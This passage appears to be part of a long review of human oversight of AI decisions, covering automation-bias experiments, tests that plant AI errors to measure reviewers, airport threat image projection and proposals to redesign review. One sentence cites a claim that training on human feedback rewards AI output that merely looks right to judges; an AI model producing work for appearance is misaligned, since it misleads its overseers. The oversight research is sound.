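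Some laws specify the qualifications a reviewer must have. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may make that decision. This rule selects reviewers by expertise, and it is demanding, since a dermatologist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery. However, being licensed doesn't ensure that a clinician has time to read the file.

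EU data protection law focuses more on how a decision is made. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice asked whether the score had in effect determined the outcome, even if a person formally had the final say. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions in this sense. A decision remains automated if the reviewer, however well qualified, merely goes along with the score.

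### Experience and the benefit of AI

Legislators and employers who ask for experience assume that it helps predict how people will perform with AI. In the most thorough test of this assumption, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw an AI's estimates for some cases but not others.

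Most of the radiologists (107) read 60 cases each, half with the AI and half without. The other 33 read each of their 60 cases both ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers. The researchers used the average estimate of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, as the right answer. If the specialists' average was 70 and a radiologist said 60, the error was 10 points.

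The researchers defined the effect of the AI on a radiologist as

effect = average error without AI − average error with AI,

so a positive number means that the AI helped. Across all findings, the effect ranged from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 1.4. Averaged over everyone it was close to zero, so an employer would have liked to know in advance who would gain and who would lose.

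To see how much such knowledge could be worth, the researchers used the radiologists' actual results to split them at the median, after adjusting each person's figure for chance, which exaggerates the differences between people. The half who benefited more gained 0.472 points on average and the other half lost 0.357, a difference of 0.828 after rounding. No other way of dividing the radiologists into two equal groups could produce a larger difference.

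The researchers then tried to predict the groups from three facts that might appear on a CV: whether the radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. They fitted a formula to half of the radiologists, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain less gained 0.091 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.070. This difference was the opposite of what was predicted, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, none of the three facts worked as a predictor on its own either. These figures are uncertain enough to allow a modest difference between the groups, but not one close to 0.828.

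### Why the researchers needed separate cases

Years of experience may be a poor measure of skill, so the researchers also tested whether each radiologist's accuracy without the AI predicted how much the AI helped. One might expect less accurate radiologists to gain the most because they have the most to learn from it.

Luck can distort a test of this. Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, and an AI makes no difference to either. On the unaided cases, one is unlucky and averages 11, while the other is lucky and averages 9. With the AI, both average 10. The radiologist who seemed weaker appears to have improved by a point and the one who seemed stronger to have worsened by a point, but both changes are due to luck in the unaided cases.

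The problem arises because the same unaided score appears on both sides of the comparison, once as the measure of skill and once in the calculation of the gain. If the AI really helps everyone equally, then regressing the gain on the unaided score gives

false slope = chance variation in unaided scores ÷ total variation in unaided scores,

which is 1 minus the reliability of the scores. With a reliability of .7, weak radiologists would seem to gain 0.3 points more for every extra point of unaided error, and the whole pattern would be imaginary.

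The remedy is to measure skill on one set of unaided cases and the gain on others, so that luck in the first set can't carry over. When the researchers did this, they found no significant relationship between skill and gain. They also deliberately ran the faulty analysis and got a highly significant slope of 0.31, or 0.36 after adjusting for measurement error. An employer who compared reviewers' results before and after introducing an AI system could easily make this mistake and conclude that it should give the system to its worst staff.

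### Why skill matters anyway

The person who gains most from AI may not be the best reviewer, so expertise could still matter even though neither experience nor skill predicted who benefited. Suppose one radiologist has an average error of 8 points and gains nothing from the AI, while another has an average error of 12 and gains 1. With the AI, the first is still better by 3 points. The size of the gain matters for deciding who should get the AI, but a reviewer should be chosen for their accuracy when using it.

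Again using separate cases, the researchers found that radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with the AI, both overall and for every individual finding except collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and shoulder fractures. With the AI, the average error was about 8 points among the radiologists with the lowest unaided error and about 15 among those with the highest. Comparing these extremes somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the figure of 0.828, which compares two halves of the group. Even so, differences in basic skill were much larger than differences in how people responded to the AI.

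This only partly restores the case for expertise. Performance on real X-rays predicted accuracy with the AI, but that performance does not appear on a CV. The researchers tested whether years of experience and subspecialty predicted the gain from AI, which leaves open whether they predict accuracy with it. An employer who wants to use this finding therefore has to measure skill.

The result is also about average error over all cases, and the AI's estimates were usually close to correct, so it doesn't show who would resist the few that were badly wrong.

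However, everyone in the study was a radiologist. Comparing people who have all qualified can't show how much qualifying helps, just as comparing professional basketball players would understate the value of height. Qualifying may help a great deal even if further years of experience add little. Testing that requires comparing experts with outsiders.

### When experts override too much

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowdworkers. Both groups read what tutors had said to students after a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise, meaning sincere, specific praise for the student's effort. They judged 20 responses with each of several screen designs. On one screen they worked alone, and on another they saw GPT-4's verdict, which was right for 16 of the 20 responses.

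These are the results in terms of catch rates and false override rates, with sensitivity (d′) calculated from the group averages.

| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |
| Catch rate | 34% | 25% |
| False override rate | 21% | 13% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Per 20 responses, the tutors caught about 0.4 more of the AI's errors, as expected if expertise helps, but they also overrode about 1.2 more of its correct verdicts. The two groups were almost equally good at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, but the tutors overrode the AI more readily. Preferring the tutors would make sense if missing an error did at least three times as much harm as overriding a correct verdict.

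About 70% of the overrides in both groups were mistaken, and the AI alone would have been right 80% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake were equally serious, it would have been better to use the AI without a reviewer.

The tutors' resistance weakened when GPT-4 gave written reasons for its verdicts. They accepted 75% of the wrong verdicts, up from 66%, and no longer differed significantly from the crowdworkers.

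The experiment shows the effect of appointing people who have the professional background but no extra skill at the task, so it doesn't establish that expertise is useless. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and they were no better at the task than the crowdworkers when both worked alone. Everyone had also completed a short training module on effective praise beforehand. The tutors seem to have been as confident as experts, though they weren't accurate enough to justify it.

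The trivia players were clearly skilled, but the better teams did not make better use of AI either. Gor and colleagues found that teams of middling ability struck the best balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. One strong team relied on the AIs too little, and one weak team relied on them too much. But with only nine teams, a correlation would have to reach about .67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real connection between skill and good use of AI.

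One error in these games seems especially relevant to experts. When a team and one of its AIs gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that highly skilled teams were particularly prone to this because they were overconfident in their first judgement. A reviewer with their own opinion can resist an AI that contradicts it, but may too readily accept one that agrees.

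### When experts defer too much

Expertise does not reliably prevent the opposite mistake. When the AI in the chest X-ray study was off by more than 80 points, the radiologists' estimates were about 17 points worse with it than without it, even though they had the image in front of them. This result comes from only 371 readings, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from it about the radiologists' mental process.

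A much larger experiment tested professionals at a task they do all the time. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some experts that the mark came from a person and others that it came from an AI, and they varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far each expert's revised mark remained from the accurate one.

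The experts were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, according to the Korean journalist 장 in *젊고 똑똑할수록 AI에 더 잘 낚인다?*. The harsh mark was 5 out of 10 for work that deserved 8, and the lenient mark was 5 for work that deserved 2. Teachers corrected the lenient mark about equally whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI. When the mark was harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the accurate mark than those who thought it came from a colleague.

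This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many teachers left the mark alone. If the teachers who thought a human had given the mark ended up one point short on average, those who thought an AI had given it would have been 1.22 points short. Both groups saw the same work and the same mark, so the extra deference must come from the AI label.

The teachers seem to have taken severity as a sign of competence. They rated the AI as more capable and responsible when it was harsh, and were sceptical of it when it was lenient. So an organisation can't assume that an expert who catches one kind of error will also catch the opposite kind. If the same thing happened with benefit claims, experienced officers would be slower to correct a system that wrongly turned people away than one that was too generous.

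The results for different kinds of teacher count particularly against selecting reviewers by credentials. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the research from Megalokonomou's university, reports that teachers with postgraduate qualifications, younger teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An employer who picked the most highly educated applicants, or those most comfortable with AI, would have favoured people who were less likely to challenge such marks.

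Some caution is in order because these traits probably overlap. Younger teachers may be more likely to have postgraduate degrees, for example, in which case the degree itself might not matter. A postgraduate degree is also not the same as skill at marking. (Nor does the finding license an employer to prefer older applicants, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.)

The subjects teachers taught may help explain why expertise sometimes helps. 장 reports that humanities teachers deferred to the AI more than other teachers did. The suggested explanation is that maths and science teachers could use clear marking criteria to justify a different mark, while humanities teachers had less to support one. This fits the original argument that experts resist a machine because they have independent grounds for disagreeing with it.

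Selecting reviewers by expertise is most attractive where nobody can say for certain which outputs are wrong, because employers can't easily test reviewers there. But those may be the fields in which experts defer to AI most, which would weaken the argument for selecting by expertise. Experts are better placed to resist AI errors where clear criteria exist, but employers could use the same criteria to test them.

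AI has also misled doctors in experiments. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 doctors classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so the physicians had to disagree with it to be right, and they did so only a little more than half the time. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. Some of their errors may have been ordinary mistakes, since the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues at that stage. Also, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and an AI that is always wrong is not typical. The result shows that medical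 training doesn't guarantee resistance to automation bias, but it doesn't show whether the experienced physicians did better than the trainees.

In the mammogram experiment in *Radiology*, wrong grades misled radiologists at every level of experience, but the most experienced were misled least. This is some evidence for appointing reviewers by expertise, though the experiment was small.

Experts may also be poor judges of how much outside information influences them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the asking price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. The experiment tested asking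 prices rather than AI advice, but it suggests that an employer shouldn't rely on an experienced reviewer's assurance that they always make up their own mind.

### Choosing among experts

The case for expertise is strongest when expertise is treated as a minimum standard. Nobody has shown that people who can't read an X-ray would be good at checking an AI that reads them, and it would be very surprising if they were. California's rule sets this kind of minimum by excluding people who lack the relevant clinical competence, without ranking the rest. Above the minimum, there is much less reason to prefer candidates with more degrees or more years of service.

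Familiarity with AI is not an obvious way to rank them either. Previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists gained from AI, and teachers who were more confident with technology tended to defer to AI more. Experience with a particular system may be more useful. When their two AIs disagreed on hard questions, the trivia teams went from picking the correct one 27% of the time to 75% over the rounds. But they kept finding out which answers had been right, which many reviewers never do. An employer can also give people this practice after hiring them, so this supports training more than selection.

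That leaves skill at the task itself, which the chest X-ray study found to be a good predictor of accuracy with AI. Employers can measure it by having candidates judge real cases without the AI, but the people who do well may not stand by their own judgement when the AI contradicts it. For that reason, the study recommends that hospitals measure how each radiologist responds to an AI system in realistic simulations before deciding who should use it.

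## The case for testing reviewers on planted errors

An organisation that wants reviewers who catch its AI's errors can test candidates on real cases with the AI's outputs attached, including some of those errors. Because the organisation knows which outputs are wrong, it can calculate each candidate's catch rate and false override rate directly, rather than inferring them from a memory test or a medical licence.

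Supporters of this approach say that indirect predictors always measure something else as well. Working memory helps people use automation in general, and a licence shows that someone once passed an exam. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as an action rather than a feeling or an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to give people the chance to overrely.

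Asking reviewers how carefully they check is no substitute for testing them on planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes visibly broken work and sometimes work with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

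*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) compared planted errors with other predictors of overreliance. For 20 minutes, 147 people treated fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles, with an AI recommending medicines. During the first ten minutes, the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong on every fourth puzzle. From people's answers to the first two of these "probe questions", the researchers could tell with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more or the less overreliant half of the group. Adding personality scores, response times and how often people agreed with the AI left the accuracy at 92%. People with a low need for cognition did overrely more, but knowing this did not improve the prediction once the researchers had the two answers.

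The 92% is probably too high. The researchers split people into two halves by their overreliance on all the puzzles in the first ten minutes, apparently including the probes, so the probe results were part of the outcome they were used to predict. This overlap also favours the probes over the personality scores. Still, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which used similar puzzles, had already found that personality was only marginally related to overreliance and that each person's overreliance rate stayed steady through the session.

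### Building the test

Suppose an insurer has an AI that recommends paying or refusing claims, and wants to test the people who will review it.

To collect errors for the test, the insurer first takes a random sample of the AI's recommendations. It has experienced claims handlers decide the same cases without seeing what the AI recommended, and keeps the cases the AI got wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-generated research, argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones and that training on human feedback rewards output that looks right to human judges. Real errors are therefore better than ones invented by a test writer, which may be much easier to spot.

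If there are too few real errors, the insurer can plant some. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking judgements in science, starts from a verified answer and introduces one known change, so the tester knows what is wrong and where.

Either way, reviewers must be able to detect the error from what they see on their screens. If the claims handlers could find it only with a document that reviewers don't get, it is reasonable for a reviewer to accept the AI's recommendation, and the case doesn't belong in the test.

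The insurer then mixes the errors among correct recommendations, ideally at the rate reviewers will see on the job. Experiments often use far more errors. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the AI was right on only 71% of problems in some settings and 64% in another. People are less likely to detect things that rarely occur, so a test with many planted errors will tend to make candidates look better than they are.

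Scoring is simple when the only options are to pay or refuse. It is harder for a written report, which can be partly correct. A candidate might reject a faulty report because they dislike a sentence that is fine, and the insurer should not count that as a catch. The insurer can identify these cases by asking candidates to point to the error.

The insurer must also decide whether to measure the quality of candidates' final decisions or their resistance to the AI. To measure resistance, it has to ask for candidates' own answers first and count only the planted cases they initially got right, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). If a candidate gets 60% of 20 planted cases right alone, only 12 are usable. An insurer that only cares about final decisions can use all 20.

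The pass mark should come from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Compared with having no reviewer, a reviewer saves, per case,

saving = e × c × M − (1 − e) × f × F,

where e is the AI's error rate on the job, c the catch rate, f the false override rate, M the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false override. With e = 5%, M = 10 and F = 1, someone who catches half the errors does more good than harm as long as they falsely override less than about 26% of the right outputs. If the two mistakes cost the same, the limit falls to under 3%. The actual pass mark should be higher, because the saving also has to cover the reviewer's wages.

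After hiring reviewers, the insurer can keep planting errors in their ordinary work to check that they still catch them. A planted refusal that a reviewer misses must never reach a customer, so the system has to restore the right recommendation before the insurer acts on the claim, or use claims that the insurer has already settled.

### How many errors a test needs

A short test can easily mistake luck for skill. Assume that candidates' true catch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two thirds of candidates are between 35% and 65%. If someone with a true catch rate of p faces n planted errors, the number they catch follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The share they catch varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Averaged over all candidates, this chance variance is

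[μ(1 − μ) − σ²] / n,

where μ is the mean true catch rate and σ the true standard deviation. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + [μ(1 − μ) − σ²] / n).

With 20 planted errors, the chance variance is (0.25 − 0.0225)/20, or about 0.0114, and the reliability is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0114), or about .66. With five errors, the reliability is about .33, so about two thirds of the variation in scores is due to chance.

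| Planted errors | Reliability | Cases needed if 5% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .33 | 100 |
| 10 | .50 | 200 |
| 20 | .66 | 400 |
| 41 | .80 | 820 |
| 91 | .90 | 1,820 |

Luck matters most for the highest and lowest scores. A candidate who catches 16 of 20 errors scores 80%, but the best estimate of their true catch rate is about 70%, because high scorers have usually been a bit lucky.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, cite the usual guidelines for such tests. A reliability of .7 is enough for a first indication, but reliability should be at least .8, and ideally above .9, if the result has consequences for the person, such as not getting the job. Under these assumptions, a hiring test would therefore need at least 41 planted errors. If errors are as rare in the test as on the job and each case takes two minutes,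 the test would take about 27 hours.

Shortening the test to 41 wrong outputs and 41 right ones brings it under three hours but makes the estimate of the false override rate much less precise. For a candidate whose true rate is 5%, the standard error rises from 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. In 1,000 cases with 950 right outputs, a rate 3.4 points higher would add about 32 wrong decisions, which is a lot when the AI makes only 50 errors.

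Shortening the test also changes how candidates should behave. On the job, an output is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong before the reviewer looks at it, but in the shortened test the odds are even. Sensible candidates will notice and override on much weaker evidence. Scoring them by d′ would help, because in theory it doesn't depend on how readily they override. Another solution is to spread a realistic test over months of ordinary work, as airports do.

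### Fictional weapons in real luggage

The principle predates airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed such suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

The airport version is called threat image projection. As bags pass through the X-ray machine, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to a few of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of these images.

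Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To estimate reliability, they repeatedly split each screener's images into two random halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. Reaching a reliability of .7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. By then, screeners were detecting so many of the images that their scores differed little. A reliability of .9 would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw in that half-year.

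These numbers are much higher than the 24 errors the formula gives for a reliability of .7, mainly because the screeners differed less in how well they detected images. If they detected 85% of the images on average, needing 93 images implies that their true detection rates had a standard deviation of about 6 points, not 15. An organisation that has already hired good reviewers may face the same problem.

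It can find out from a pilot test. Buser and colleagues confirmed that reliability grew with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁),

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. If a pilot with 20 planted errors has a reliability of .5, a test needs to be four times as long, with 80 errors, to reach .8.

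The researchers also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners stopped the items in 79% of the tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. The scores covered the six months before and after each covert test, so this is not strictly a forecast. Screeners detected a higher share of the fictional threats than of the real items, which makes the scores better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

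Whether such a system can measure false alarms depends on how it creates the images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied both cabin bags and checked luggage. For cabin bags, the system couldn't properly distinguish false alarms from justified ones. Individual screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags, so a high detection rate might only mean that a screener raised alarms often. Checked luggage was screened out of the passengers' sight, so the system could show prepared images of whole bags, half of them harmless, and record false alarms as well. Reliability for checked luggage passed .9 after six months, while for cabin bags it never exceeded .58. The cabin images were also easier, which probably explains some of the difference.

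Airports can test applicants too. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (2006), Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger describe a pre-employment test with 256 X-ray images, half of which contain a gun or knife. They argue that training only partly improves the ability to recognise a weapon from an odd angle or under other objects, so employers should look for people who already have it.

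The airport evidence supports using planted items to compare people who search for rare dangers. It is less direct evidence about automation bias. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study didn't detect explosives automatically, so the screeners had no advice to follow or resist.

### Proposals for AI reviewers

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing the same with AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation tests whether its staff recognise mistakes in the AI's advice. Hunter and colleagues discuss healthcare as an example and want drills to become standard practice in risk management.

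Regulators have started to consider this kind of test. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option, in which deliberately misleading information is used to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful. The exercises are only a suggestion, whereas the ICO expects measures such as qualifications, training and manageable caseloads.

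Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation meets the oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseers know they tend to overtrust AI. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. The other is to watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. That takes researchers trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, which small firms may not be able to afford, so the paper suggests starting with the checklist and testing only where it gives no clear answer.

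A test with planted errors measures the whole review arrangement, including the reviewers, the screen and the workload, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the organisation needs different reviewers.

People who rate AI outputs online sometimes face a simpler entry test. Swaroop and colleagues required recruits to solve three practice puzzles before starting, and 52 of 207 failed. This tests whether people can do the task, but not whether they can do it when an AI gives them a wrong answer. Those who passed still differed on the probe questions, so an employer who screens raters would have reason to test both abilities.

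### Matching cases and assistance to the reviewer

Planted errors can also help an organisation decide which reviewer should get which cases. Suppose reviewer C catches 80% of an AI's errors on mammograms of dense breast tissue and 40% on other mammograms, while reviewer D catches 50% and 70%. If both kinds of scan are equally common and contain equally many errors, assigning them at random catches 60% of the errors. Giving C all the dense scans and D the rest catches 75%, without adding staff or work.

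However, each of the four catch rates has to be measured with a separate set of planted errors. With 20 errors in each set, the 30-point difference between C and D on dense scans has a standard error of about 14 points. Smaller differences could easily be luck. An organisation with dozens of reviewers and many kinds of case would need thousands of planted errors.

An algorithm called a contextual bandit can use planted errors more efficiently. For each case, it chooses an option, observes how well the choice worked, and gradually favours the options that did best on similar cases while occasionally trying the others. If the options are reviewers, it learns whom to send each case to. To do this it needs to know which decisions were right, and with planted errors the right answer is known in advance.

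*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to a closely related problem. The paper presents Modiste, a tool that learns which kind of support to give each person, such as the consensus of experts or a language model's prediction. The researchers tested it in simulations and with people on image and language tasks, and found it useful in practice when people benefited from support. Choosing among reviewers would be harder in one respect, because the best reviewer can't take every case, whereas any number of people can see the same prediction.

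Swaroop and colleagues adapted the assistance to how much each person overrelied on the AI. In their second experiment, they used two easy probe questions to identify overreliers after about six minutes. Overreliers then saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was certain, while everyone else saw it on every puzzle. Overreliers were more accurate under this policy than under the alternatives, which included always showing the recommendation first. The choice of policy made little difference for the other group.

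In this experiment, though, the AI was uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and only then. The policy could therefore hide every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to follow it. Real systems are sometimes confidently wrong, and hiding uncertain recommendations would not protect anyone from those errors.

A related approach adapts the AI's help to each person's skill and need for cognition. According to Harvard's engineering school, researchers ran two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, in which participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. Software decided each time whether to show a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. Participants decided more accurately with this software than when they always got a recommendation.

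Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), an AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen financial decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the remaining advice, while others tended to accept less. An organisation that starts withholding advice should retest its reviewers, because their earlier scores came from different conditions.

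### Objections to planted errors

People try harder when they know someone is testing them. An applicant may check everything carefully during a two-hour test, then accept whatever the AI recommends during routine work. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail, since someone who misses clear errors while trying to impress an employer is unlikely to do better when bored. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit the answer. Reviewers who find errors only when asked to look for them are able to check but don't do so habitually, so reminding them may work better than replacing them.

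Planting errors during ordinary work largely avoids the problem, because reviewers know errors will be planted but not when. There is little evidence that scores on artificial tests carry over to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so the comparison with covert tests at airports is especially valuable.

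A second worry is that reviewers learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with fictional threats. About a third looked wrong, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Screeners could learn to look for such oddities, which real weapons don't have. But nearly all the odd images showed loose items in trays, and only 8% of bag images had these problems.

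Errors that the AI really made don't have this defect, which is another reason to collect them. But reviewers may recognise errors they have seen before, so the organisation has to keep replacing the errors it uses. Feedback can also mislead reviewers. When the airport system reports that a bag contains no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all.

The AI's errors also change between versions. A reviewer who was good at catching one version's invented invoice numbers may miss the next version's subtler misreadings of a contract. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a model update can make a whole collection of planted errors obsolete in a day. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open whether organisations should retest after every update. Retesting takes more work as the AI improves, because at an error rate of 1%, experts have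 to check about 2,000 outputs to find 20 errors. An organisation could reduce retesting by first trying the new errors on a few reviewers and retesting everyone only if the results differ from before.

Finally, a test can penalise people for trusting a reliable AI, even if the test scores false overrides as well as catches, because checking takes time. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a missed error costs £200 and a proper check takes £5 worth of the reviewer's time. Accepting an output unchecked costs £2 on average, so a reviewer who doesn't check saves the organisation money. A test that gives people unlimited time and fails those who don't use it would reject reviewers for a sensible habit. The organisation should give candidates the same time per case as they will have at work. If nearly everyone then misses the errors, choosing different people is unlikely to help much.

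## The case for designing the review process instead

If nearly everyone misses an AI's errors under ordinary working conditions, it makes more sense to change the conditions than to select different reviewers. Those who argue for redesign can accept that some reviewers are better than others, but they think these differences matter less than the conditions all reviewers face, such as seeing the AI's answer before they have looked at the case, a long run of correct outputs, and little feedback on which decisions turned out wrong. A better process also helps every reviewer, including future hires, and doesn't require the employer to predict anyone's performance.

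Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments offer some support for designing the review process instead. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle roughly doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they rejected, and nobody had selected these people for resistance to chatbots.

Careful selection also hasn't protected airline pilots from bad design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Boeing added software to the 737 Max to help keep the plane stable but didn't explain it well to pilots. Two planes crashed, killing 346 people, and a third narrowly escaped. US investigators found that on all three flights the pilots' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed. The pilots weren't simply accepting bad advice, so this isn't a pure case of automation bias, but they had passed much stricter selection than a reviewer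 of benefit claims is likely to face.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Much of the argument for redesign draws on Ben Green's 2022 survey of policies that require people to oversee algorithms. As Laux summarises it, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and judge the accuracy of its predictions poorly. Such a policy can then create a false sense of security, because an organisation believes that somebody will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

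Organisations usually introduce an AI system when it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the staff to correct it. Green and others doubt that training can fully close this performance gap. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful if the two make mistakes on different cases.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to public bodies. Before using an algorithm, a public body would have to justify its use in a written report and give evidence that its form of oversight works. If no evidence exists, it should run experiments with people using the algorithm. Laux supports this where people agree on what counts as a good result, as they do about avoiding deaths and injuries. It is harder to measure whether reviewers protect people's rights, and Laux warns that a written justification could make the answer look more certain than it is.

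Green's conclusion is about how people perform in general. It is a good reason not to trust oversight by default, but it doesn't show that nobody could do the job well. An employer might even meet the demand for evidence by showing that its reviewers had passed a realistic test.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux's own proposal comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can safely trust a democracy because its rules assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office limit the damage. Laux would treat the overseers of AI in the same way, expecting some to lack competence and others to have bad incentives. Laux derives six principles from this assumption, mainly for public bodies.

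The principle of justification requires an organisation to explain why it uses an AI system and to show that its overseers can do their job. Green's experiments address the second requirement. Laux would also test how incentives affect overseers' work.

Periodical mandates limit how long someone holds an oversight role. Laux has outside auditors in mind, who may be lenient with a company so that it will hire them again. Rotation weakens that motive, but it also removes auditors once they have got to know a system. Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

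Some decisions are made by several people for much the same reason that a jury has twelve members. A group is harder to corrupt than one person, and its members' biases may cancel out. The EU's AI Act applies this idea to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. At least two people must verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Laux, writing about the draft Act, notes that it gave no reason for requiring a second person, and suggests the aim may have been to guard against bad motives. Laux would add a third person to improve accuracy, because two are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgements. This seems too pessimistic when both people must confirm a match, since either can stop a false one. But the second person adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a paper about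 AI in recruitment, crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. It may therefore be better for two reviewers to check a match separately, without hearing each other's answer.

In "limited competence of institutions", "competence" means legal powers. No single body should control all oversight, and auditors and appeals bodies should be able to check first-degree overseers. Laux wants several such bodies with similar technical skill, because otherwise the rest will tend to defer to the most skilled.

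Justiciability and accountability mean that people can complain about a decision, appeal it or go to court. Laux also considers making overseers liable when they are negligent, as doctors already are.

Organisations should be transparent about the human oversight as well as the AI. They should disclose, in terms ordinary people can understand, whether a person really takes part in decisions, whether that person relies on other AI tools, and how overseers performed in tests.

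Laux expects these principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence, and thinks rotation could make auditors less competent. Rotation and limited powers also apply only to second-degree overseers. A benefits officer who means well but follows a wrong output needs more specific help. To find out what works, researchers have to change particular features of the work and see whether people make fewer mistakes.

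### Warnings and more detailed scores

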